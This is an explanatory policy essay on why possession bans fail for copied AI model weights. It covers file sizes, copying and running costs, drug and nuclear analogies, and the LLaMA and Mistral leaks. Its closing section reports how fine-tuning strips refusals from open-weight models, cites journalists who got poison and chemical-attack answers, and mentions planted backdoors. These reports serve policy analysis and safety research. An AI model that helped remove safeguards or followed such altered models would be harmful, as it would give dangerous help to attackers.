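# Why possession bans stop working once AI model weights have been copied

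## What does a ban on possession assume about the thing it bans?

Governments control firearms, narcotics, plutonium and many other dangerous things partly by forbidding people to possess them. This suits physical objects, because police who seize a stolen rifle leave the thief without it. The weights of a trained AI model are a file of numbers that can be copied. When police recover a stolen copy, the developer gains nothing because it still had the original, and the thief may already have made other copies.

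Legislators have some reason to care about model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in developing biological weapons. If a model can give that help, banning its possession is an obvious response. Prosecutors already use possession laws routinely for guns and drugs.

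### Control plus knowledge

A possession offence is the crime of knowingly having a forbidden thing under one's control, whether or not one has used it. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 is a typical British example. According to *Drug Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, the offender has a controlled drug in hand or under control and knows that the item is there. The person need not know that the item is a controlled drug, though someone who had no reason to suspect it has a defence. Allen and Edwards (2017), in *Misuse of Drugs Act Offences*, complain that Parliament left the word "possession" rather vague, and the courts had to define it. Monaghan (2022), in *Criminal Law Directions*, gives the rule from the House of Lords case of Warner (1969) that nobody can possess a thing without knowing that it exists.

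American courts recognize two kinds of possession. Someone holding a gun has actual possession, while someone who lacks custody of it but has the power and intent to control it has constructive possession. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the second kind in *Henderson v. United States* (2015). Tony Henderson, a Border Patrol agent facing a marijuana charge, had handed his guns to the FBI as a condition of bail. His guilty plea made him a felon, and federal law bars felons from possessing guns, so he asked the FBI to transfer them to a friend who had agreed to buy them. The FBI refused because it considered such a transfer constructive possession. The Court disagreed, holding that the test is whether the felon could afterwards use the guns or direct their use. The FBI had the guns throughout, and everyone involved could assume that after any transfer the guns would be only in their new location.

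Possession offences are attractive because they let the state step in early. Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, sets out a scale that runs from simple possession, through possession with intent, to attempt and finally use, with simple possession farthest from any injury. A prosecutor doesn't need a victim or, under some statutes, even proof of knowledge. Dubber, who regards this approach as the ruin of criminal law, counted 153 possession offences in New York. They led to 106,565 arrests there in 1998, and only 295 of those cases reached a verdict from a judge or jury. He says nearly all defendants plead guilty because there is little left to dispute once the police have found the item.

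### Scarce, physical, and gone once seized

Possession bans are an efficient way to control guns and drugs because they are scarce, they are physical and so leave traces, and seizing them reduces the total supply. Nobody had to write these facts into the statutes.

Licensing and customs checks rely on scarcity. Rifles come from a few factories, importers and dealers. A state that inspects those suppliers need not watch everyone else, and a person who wants a rifle illegally has to find a supplier willing to take the risk. If anybody could make a rifle at home for free, the state would have no suppliers to inspect and would have to search homes instead.

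Detecting and proving possession depend on the banned thing being physical. A gun has weight and shape, and it makes a bulge in a coat. Dubber observes that American police have become expert at reading such bulges, and a possession case begins and ends with a search. Physical things also sit in one place at a time. Dubber quotes an old doctrine of property law, which held that if we concede possession of a movable object to one person we "must almost of necessity deny it to the other". Criminal courts have relaxed the doctrine, so prosecutors can charge everyone in a car with possessing a pistol under the seat, but the charges all concern the same pistol.

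A possession ban also assumes that seizing one unit of the banned thing leaves one fewer in the world. Conviction punishes the holder, but forfeiture removes the danger, and it does so only if that assumption holds. The CPS tells prosecutors to apply for the forfeiture and destruction of fentanyl exhibits. This makes sense because fentanyl is what economists call a rival good, meaning that when one person has a gram, nobody else can have that gram. A non-rival good is one that a person can have without anyone else having less of it. If police destroy one copy of a non-rival good, every other holder still has as much as before.

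### Plutonium by the kilogram

Nuclear material is the clearest case in which all three assumptions hold. Plutonium is produced in reactors, which are hard to hide and which few people own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its methods show what tracking possession requires, although its inspectors do not enforce criminal law against individuals.

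Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency use a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. The agency's 2022 glossary sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

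The accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. Operators divide their plants into areas, log whatever enters or leaves each area, and from time to time measure what is on hand. The gap between the books and the measurements is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose an area starts with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. The books then show 210. If the operator measures 209, someone has to account for the missing kilogram. MUF should be zero for material that comes as countable items, but some gap is normal for bulk material such as powders, because no measurement is exact.

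Inspectors also have to arrive in time. The IAEA estimates how long it would take to turn each form of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these times to decide how quickly it must be able to detect a diversion.

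The system has weaknesses. The agency expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when a reprocessing plant accounts for its plutonium, so at a plant with 800 kilograms, one standard deviation is 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. That is one reason to use seals, surveillance and environmental samples as well as weighing. The threshold is also open to argument. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be politically charged for an agency short of money.

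But everyone in these disputes about kilograms accepts that stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory, and that recovering 8 kilograms leaves the thief with 8 kilograms less. Copying a file removes nothing from the developer's inventory, so the same equation gives zero after every theft.

### Drugs and the price of replacement

Illegal drugs only partly fit these assumptions. They are physical, and British prosecutors have to prove that they are. In heroin and cocaine cases, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) wants a forensic statement that includes the weight. Drugs are less reliably scarce. The CPS attributes a significant increase in the availability of fentanyl to bulk production in China and online sales. It puts a potentially fatal amount at 0.002 grams, so a kilogram parcel holds half a million such doses. Chemists can also switch to compounds that the law has not yet listed.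 In March 2024 Britain had to add 14 nitazenes, another family of opioids, to its most serious class of drugs, and some chemical relatives of fentanyl are still not controlled drugs.

Seizing drugs works to a limited extent. A dealer who loses a kilogram no longer has it, and to replace it he has to buy another and bring it past the same police and the same border. How much the loss hurts the trade depends on the drug and the cost of replacing it, and it may not hurt much where production is cheap. Still, a ban can work by making the drug more expensive and riskier to sell, even if police never find most of it. A seized file, by contrast, can be replaced for almost nothing.

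### What the file contains

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of arithmetic steps. The weights are numbers the computer uses in those steps, and together with the code that runs them, they make up the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that reported on openly available weights in 2024, describes weights as the values a model has learned in training.

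In training, a developer feeds a model examples (for a language model, text cut into trillions of small units), and a program adjusts the model's weights until its outputs come close to what the developer wants. When the model runs, a computer uses the weights to calculate an answer without changing them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore use the model without repeating the expensive training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from using more computing power on each answer, and a person who holds the weights can do both.

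Fine-tuning, the most common kind of refinement, is further training of a finished model on new data, which can add skills or remove safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to stop a model from helping with harm. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the filters off and remove the refusals by fine-tuning. According to NTIA, fine-tuning takes far less money, knowledge and computing power than training from scratch. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, and argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. Each fine-tuned model is a new file with different numbers, so a ban that listed forbidden files one by one would soon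 miss new versions, just as drug schedules miss new compounds that chemists make by altering banned ones.

Distillation gives one model some of a stronger model's abilities without copying the stronger model's weights. Someone asks the stronger model a great many questions and trains the other model on the answers. A law against possessing those weights would not cover the model trained this way.

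The remaining distinctions concern who has the file. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and other people use the model only through an online service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are leaked when someone who is allowed to have them passes them on without permission, and stolen when someone breaks into the developer's systems and takes them. OpenAI has both hosted models and released weights. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, but went back to the old version because outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

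How far copies of the weights have spread matters more for control than how they got out. Diffusion is the spread of copies to holders whom neither the developer nor a government can list. Publishing popular weights causes diffusion almost by definition, but a theft may not. An intelligence service that steals a rival country's best model has strong reasons to keep the file to itself. If it does, there are two holders instead of one, which is bad for the developer but is not yet diffusion.

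### The claim to test

The thesis is that controlling possession works only before the weights spread. While the developer is the sole holder, weights are rather like plutonium. They have one source, the file sits on known machines in known buildings, and deleting every copy there would remove it from the world. These conditions depend on good security, though, and one unnoticed copy can end them. Once the weights have spread, a court can still convict someone caught with the file. The conviction may be just, and it may frighten others, but it does not meaningfully reduce the number of copies, which nobody knows.

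NTIA's policy analysis reached a similar view. It found that widely released weights are difficult to "un-release", and that any restriction on availability will do most for models that are not yet widely available. It also noted that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator to receive a legal demand. If hardware stays scarce while weights are easy to copy, the machines might still provide some of what possession law needs. How much they provide depends partly on the cost of copying the weights and the cost of running them.

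## What does it cost to copy a model's weights, and to run them?

Anyone with a fast internet connection can copy one of the largest open-weight models in an evening and store it on a single consumer hard drive. Running it at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips, which few people own and which rents for tens of dollars an hour. A possession ban can therefore do very little to stop copying, though enforcers have somewhat more chance of controlling the servers, at least for the biggest models.

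### From parameters to gigabytes

Engineers measure a model by its number of parameters, which for a language model is nearly the same as its number of weights. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A small model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, fits in a 3.5-gigabyte (GB) file. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second transfers it in 28 seconds.

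Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the model's weights in July 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model in the world. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with weights in a 4-bit format. By the formula, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes (TB).

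The real download is somewhat bigger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put it at 1.56 TB, and Hyperstack (2026), which rents out AI hardware, measured 96 pieces totalling 1,560.94 GB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Part of the excess comes from the 4-bit format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to each group of 32 weights. These scaling factors alone bring the file to about 1.49 TB. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot did not shrink. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists several, including the attention layers (which relate each word to earlier ones) and the component that reads images.

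Amazon's Ergo is an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists its file size as 626 GB at 4 bits per parameter, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 2.22 TB at 16 bits. The formula predicts 550 GB, 1.1 TB and 2.2 TB. It is nearly exact at 16 bits and about an eighth too low at 4 bits, which is accurate enough to judge whether someone can carry the file away.

Transferring K3's 1.56 TB of weights takes about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about a day and a half on a 100-megabit home line. The size may hinder a thief who has to get the file out of a guarded network, but it hardly matters to people who copy it afterwards.

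If a 2 TB drive costs $200, then a copy of K3 costs $200, ignoring the internet connection, which the recipient is probably paying for anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4, a model three years older than K3, had cost more than $100 million. That is more than 500,000 times as much as the copy. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and drive prices change, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

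### The first copy and all the others

Non-rival goods such as weights usually have a high first-copy cost and a marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit once the first exists) close to zero. If F is the first-copy cost, c the marginal cost and n the number of copies, then

average cost per copy = F/n + c

If the first-copy cost F is $100 million and the cost of each copy c is $200, the average cost per copy is about $100 million for one copy, $100,200 for a thousand and $300 for a million. A rifle factory also has a first-copy cost, in design and tooling, but each additional rifle still requires steel, labour and transport.

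Economists usually treat this as the producer's problem. Someone who copies a film pays c and none of F, so pirates can undercut the studio, which may never recover what it spent. Copyright and secrecy are both meant to prevent this by excluding people who haven't paid. The developer of a hosted model relies mostly on secrecy. If the weights get out, the developer can no longer exclude people who won't pay, and the state, which relied on the same secrecy, can no longer exclude people it considers dangerous.

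The timing of these costs also makes a possession ban harder to enforce. Training is slow, expensive and hard to hide, but it ends before there are any copies to ban. The copying that the ban is meant to stop happens later and costs almost nothing.

Altered weights can be copied too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after one person has stripped a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, that person can pass the altered version to many others, who don't have to do the skilled work themselves.

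### Enforcement as a tax

Drug policy has the best-developed theory of how enforcement affects a market it cannot shut down. Reuter and Kleiman set it out in *Risks and Prices* (1986), and Caulkins and Reuter restated and revised it in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010). When police seize drugs and jail dealers, the remaining dealers charge more, partly to replace lost stock and partly to compensate for the danger. Enforcement therefore acts like a tax that buyers pay through higher prices, which leads some of them to buy less.

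Some invented figures show how the tax builds up. Suppose a gram costs a dealer $20 and police seize one gram in five. He has to buy five grams to sell four, so his cost per gram sold rises to $25. If he also wants $50,000 a year for risking prison, and sells 1,000 grams a year, he needs another $50 per gram, so enforcement has raised the total from $20 to $75.

Suppose someone shares a file under equally strict enforcement. When police delete a copy, the sharer makes another for the price of some disk space. This person also wants $50,000 a year for risking prison, but 100,000 people download the file in that time, so the charge comes to 50 cents each. Reuter and Kleiman similarly found that raising the risk to drug importers has only a modest effect on the street price, because each importer handles so many grams. Someone who shares weights is in a similar position, except that their supply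 never runs out.

Most people who share weights charge nothing, so enforcement cannot raise the price and can only make them stop. That may be easier than stopping a drug dealer, since a volunteer loses no income by quitting, and a harsh law might well cut the number of people sharing a banned model from thousands to dozens. But dozens could still supply everybody who wanted the file, and they would tend to be the people who fear prosecution least or who live where prosecutors cannot reach them.

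Tougher enforcement has been a disappointing way to raise prices, even for drugs. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller was more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research and concluded that prohibition itself keeps prices far above those of a legal market. They found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises them further, though the studies are few and have serious problems. If the same were true of weights, most of the benefit of banning a model would come at the start, when law-abiding websites and companies dropped it, and later raids would add little.

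Caulkins and Reuter also suspect that enforcement is better at stopping a mass drug market from forming than at shrinking one. On their account, a drug can settle into either a small market with high prices or a large one with low prices. They admit that their idea is hard to test, but it seems more persuasive for model weights, because the number of holders can grow so fast.

### Nine hundred and ninety out of a thousand

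Suppose police seize 990 of the 1,000 illegal rifles in a country. That removes 99 per cent of the supply, and anyone who wants to add to the remaining ten has to make a rifle or smuggle one in.

Suppose instead that there are 1,000 copies of K3 and police delete 990. Any one of the ten remaining holders can restore the supply. If every holder sends the file to one new person, and then all of them do so again, the number of copies doubles each time:

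10 → 20 → 40 → 80 → 160 → 320 → 640 → 1,280

Seven rounds of copying restore the supply. At 1 gigabit per second, each round takes about three and a half hours, so recovery takes roughly a day. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it takes a little over three minutes. If police had missed only one copy of K3, recovery would have taken ten rounds, or about 35 hours. Finding nine of the last ten copies therefore delays recovery by about ten hours.

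Police would have to find every copy, not just most of them. If there are 1,000 copies and police have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Raising the success rate to 99.9 per cent brings that chance to 37 per cent. Real searches are not independent, because one raid may turn up many copies. But the last few holders are probably the most careful.

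The example assumes that people who want the file can easily find someone willing to share it. If the ten surviving copies belong to a criminal gang that prefers to keep them to itself, or to hobbyists too frightened to share them, the number may stay at ten for a long time. Enforcement can make willing sharers harder to find, which is the best argument for getting websites to take files down.

It also leaves out trust. Someone who downloads weights from a stranger cannot tell by looking whether the stranger has altered them. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people handle a model in turn, any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger that only the saboteur knows). Police could exploit this by releasing sabotaged copies.

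Files also get corrupted. K3 comes in 96 pieces, and one damaged piece can make the model useless. A program can calculate a short fingerprint, called a checksum, from any file, and practically any change to the file changes the checksum. A recipient who has the developer's original checksums can therefore easily test a copy from anyone for damage or tampering. This doesn't work for a fine-tuned version whose maker is anonymous, because the recipient has no trusted checksum for comparison. So the thousand-copy example exaggerates how quickly a banned model would come back, especially an altered one, but ten willing holders could still bring it back.

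### The machines stay scarce

To run a model, a computer has to load the file of weights into memory. AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, and the weights need to be in the fast memory attached to them. The computer also needs memory for data about the conversation so far. In many models this data grows with every word, but *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, explains that most of K3's layers store a fixed amount. The memory needed is therefore roughly the size of the file plus a margin.

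K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes 896 groups of parameters called experts, of which the model uses 16 per token. Using so few at a time saves a lot of arithmetic but not much memory, because the next token may use a different 16.

Someone willing to wait could leave the weights on a drive and read them as needed. At 4 bits, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB. A drive that reads 7 GB a second would need more than seven seconds to supply them for each token, so a 500-token page would take about an hour. Anyone with the file can therefore get some output from the model, but output this slow is of little use for tasks that run to millions of tokens.

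Hardware is no real barrier to running a small model. The 7-billion-parameter model fits in the memory of an 8 GB laptop, even with the overhead in real files. An older model hosted on Hugging Face in a nominal 4-bit format takes up 5 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 4.4 GB.

Ornith 1.5, with 397 billion parameters, is a middling model by 2026 standards. Hugging Face's *Ornith 1.5 397B MXFP4* describes a 239 GB version made to fit on one AMD chip with 288 GB of memory. For a larger model, vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* specifies eight Nvidia H200 chips, or about 640 GB of total memory.

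Estimates of the hardware K3 needs vary widely depending on how it will be used. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which suits a company serving many customers at once. The minimum for a single copy is much lower. According to Hyperstack, the official instructions at launch called for one server with eight of Nvidia's new B300 chips. CoreWeave, another rental company, also uses at least eight chips of that generation per copy. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for running the model, also lists two servers of older H200s.

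Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, an even older chip that was not on the official list. The service was working eleven minutes after the software started, and the chips cost $64 an hour in total, or $2 each. The table uses that $2 rate to estimate the rent for running Ornith on four H100s, which together have enough memory for it.

| Model | File at 4 bits | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware for one copy | Rent per hour |
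|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (7 billion parameters) | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | A laptop | None |
| Ornith 1.5 (397 billion) | 239 GB | 32 minutes | One 288 GB chip, or four H100s | About $8 on H100s |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | Eight B300s, or 32 H100s | $64 on H100s |

An evening of four hours with K3 would cost $256 on these terms. Keeping the same machines for a year would cost about $560,000.

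### Smaller numbers and newer chips

Quantisation, or storing weights with fewer bits per number, has already cut these costs a lot. Developers have commonly kept weights at 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one, and a scaling factor shared by each group of weights stretches those 16 values to suit the group. At 16 bits, Ornith is about 790 GB and would need three of the AMD chips that can each hold the whole 4-bit version.

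Rounding makes a model somewhat less accurate. Moonshot reduced the damage by imitating the rounding during the later stages of training, so that K3 learned to work with coarse numbers. But this also means that people who download K3 already have the small version. Quantisation can't keep producing savings as large as it has so far. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts a file to a quarter of its size, but going from 4 to 2 would only halve it again and leave four possible values for each weight, probably with a noticeable loss of quality.

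Better chips may help more. K3 fits on eight B300s, where Hyperstack needed 32 H100s, because each B300 has more memory. Rents don't necessarily fall as quickly, since new chips cost more and a shortage can raise the price of old ones. Still, a buyer with a fixed budget can expect to run larger models over time.

The same hardware can also run better weights when they are released. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published a successor to K3 in November 2026. Spheron (2026), which also sells computing time, found that the new file was the same size and ran on one server with eight B300s. Agent Arena ranks models by their net improvement over the average model on real users' tasks. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, reported that K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 per cent, against 0.9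 per cent for K3. Someone who had rented a server for K3 could get this improvement by downloading the new file.

### One copy or a thousand

A person who runs K3 alone pays for a whole cluster and leaves most of it idle. One user drawing 50 tokens a second from Hyperstack's machines would get 180,000 tokens an hour, at about $356 per million. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) found that a busy service giving each user the same speed could run for about 10 cents per million. That figure covers tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, which overstates the gap, but sharing is still far cheaper.

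Ordinary users therefore have good reason to buy access from a company that runs the model for many people. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for K3, and ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports prices of $1 and $3 for Ergo on Amazon's cloud. Such a company can filter requests and close accounts. Someone who wants to avoid filters and monitoring has to rent or buy the whole machine, but the $256 rental price for an evening would do little to stop a person with a serious plan.

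Running a thousand copies of K3 at once takes 8,000 new chips, at eight per copy. CoreWeave fits up to nine copies in a rack, so they would fill 112 racks. Renting Hyperstack's older chips instead would cost $64,000 an hour at its listed price, or about $560 million a year. A large customer would get a discount, and each copy can handle many tasks at the same time, so an operator who wants a thousand tasks done in parallel needs far fewer than a thousand copies. Even so, a fleet near this scale needs a data centre, a power supply and somebody to sell or rent it the chips. Rules on cloud hosts could still apply to it after the weights had spread everywhere.

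Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write their framework, has an interest in that conclusion because it releases large open-weight models itself. The conclusion is right about running many copies, and probably about fine-tuning K3, which generally takes more memory than running it. It is much less convincing about running a single copy, because Hyperstack has published a guide to the whole procedure, the software is free, and a small criminal group could afford $64 an hour. The hardware argument does not apply to models that fit on a laptop.

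## What happened when someone tried to take released weights back?

Meta is the best-known developer to have tried to take weights back. When the weights of its LLaMA models leaked in March 2023, it closed one download link within hours, and within weeks it got GitHub, a website for sharing code, to remove hundreds of projects. People could still get the weights elsewhere, and Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models itself.

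### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered researchers four language models called LLaMA, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested. People at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for the weights if they agreed not to use them commercially. Meta considered each application and sent approved applicants a download link, so at first it could have listed everyone who had a copy.

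On Friday 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to LLaMA's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, and anyone with the whole file can supply others, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that LLaMA was soon available through several torrents.

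Shawn Presser, a developer who posts as shawwn, described what he did next in an interview with The Verge, a technology news site, on 6 March. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found the link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and the weights downloaded from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed, all four models would take about 18 minutes to download, assuming the usual 16 bits per parameter. Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours.

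Presser then copied the weights to Cloudflare, a company that rents out online storage. Storage companies normally charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which can cost thousands of dollars for a popular model, but Cloudflare had a service without that charge. Ninety minutes after he started, he had a complete copy online and had changed his download script, llama-dl, to fetch it from there. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he guessed that thousands of them downloaded the model.

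Meta also started asking websites to take copies down. By 8 March, Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* had reported one such request. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, had posted a notice that Meta considered a user's copy an unauthorised distribution and a copyright infringement. He warned people against uploading the weights, and the user's copy went offline.

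### Four hundred and three copies of a script

On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against one repository (a project published on GitHub), Presser's llama-dl. GitHub users can easily make copies of each other's repositories, called forks. OpSec Online, which wrote the notice for Meta, stated that it had reviewed a representative number of forks and believed that all or most of them also infringed Meta's rights. Because of that claim, and because llama-dl and its forks numbered more than 100, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories.

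Those repositories held the download script, not the weights. Removing a script makes a model harder to find, but it doesn't affect the files the script fetches. Meta would have needed a separate request to remove the copy at Cloudflare, and the torrents didn't depend on GitHub. The figure of 403 therefore doesn't show how many copies of LLaMA Meta recovered, and nobody knows how many copies there were.

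Copyright notices gave Meta a quick way to make websites act without identifying anyone who had the weights, so the notices required nothing of those people. On 6 June, three months after the leak, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked how Meta was changing its policies in response to LLaMA's "unrestrained availability".

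### What people did with LLaMA

People were running LLaMA on ordinary equipment within weeks. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions one person who ran the largest model on a single Nvidia A100 chip and another who ran the 13-billion-parameter model on a MacBook. Presser found that LLaMA's poor early reputation came largely from the default settings in Meta's code, and he got much better answers after changing them. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the model into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, Meta's approval process would not have prevented that misuse even if the weights had never leaked.

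Researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions, but held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked file. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly complained to CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious person who went looking for it.

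After the leak, Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported that Meta would continue its open research practices. Bengio and colleagues record that it has since kept releasing Llama models with open weights, including Llama 4. It is unclear whether the leak influenced that decision, but once Meta was giving away newer models, it had little reason to keep chasing copies of the old one. We therefore can't infer from the LLaMA case how much a government could reduce the supply of a banned model by pursuing copies for years.

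### Mistral's leak, and thefts nobody has confirmed

Early in 2024, an unfamiliar model called "miqu" appeared online. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it spread from 4chan and matched or beat the best open model from the French developer Mistral in most early tests by users. In one test, only GPT-4 did better. Some people suspected Mistral of leaking the model for publicity.

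Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that the model was his company's. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said miqu was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantised, and Mistral had put a watermark in it, a hidden mark that identifies a file.

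Neither leak required breaking into a developer's systems. An employee of one of Mistral's customers passed the weights on, and Presser believed that one of the researchers Meta had approved did the same with LLaMA. Both companies could probably trace the source, Mistral from its watermark and Meta by comparing the link in the torrent with the links it had sent out. Tracing a leaker helps a company sue or cut off the person responsible, and the prospect of being traced may deter others, but it doesn't bring back any copies.

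A theft of weights from a leading developer would be a more serious test, but Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases. This is only modest reassurance, because a company may not notice that someone has copied its files, or may prefer to keep quiet about it. Still, there was no public example by then of anyone trying to recover stolen weights, so the evidence about recalls comes from leaks and from models that people published on purpose.

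### Why a surviving copy can be worse than the original

OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update for everyone because it hosted the model. A developer that has published its weights can release a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. Bengio and colleagues add that companies that build an open-weight model into their own products inherit its weaknesses, including any vulnerability to attack.

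Removing a surviving copy's refusals can also make it more dangerous than the version the developer released, even though this adds no new knowledge to the model.

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with their refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). The count covers only models altered by what is now the most common method, so the total is higher. But several listings may be versions of the same model, and some may have hardly any users.

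The Financial Times tested altered models that month with Alice, a company that sells AI safety testing. The Irish Times republished the newspaper's report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

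The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and one person can account for many downloads. He also claimed to have altered Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this is a known problem affecting all open models, and that it tests its models thoroughly before launch. The tests do not show whether the altered models' answers would have helped an attacker more than an internet search.

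Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of technology, ran a pilot study of how 27 models respond to requests for help with terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that the models refused outright in 57 per cent of nearly 2,500 responses. Someone had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the models, and those two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Two models are a very small sample, and a model that complies may still give a wrong answer. Removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse.

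The safeguards on the ordinary models were not very strong either. The models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent when the testers kept the same technical content but gave research as their reason. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would turn up. Removing a model's safeguards adds little danger for requests it already answers. Removing them matters most for subjects where the safeguards work well, such as explosives, on which the models refused about 80 per cent of requests.

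The altered models are unlikely to be just the badly protected ones. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study of 21 leading open-weight models in which researchers bypassed the safeguards of every model by modifying it.

Developers may have more success if they keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. OpenAI left dangerous material out of the training data for its gpt-oss models. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that such models could be naive about malicious users. Still, this protection is part of the weights, so every copy has it.

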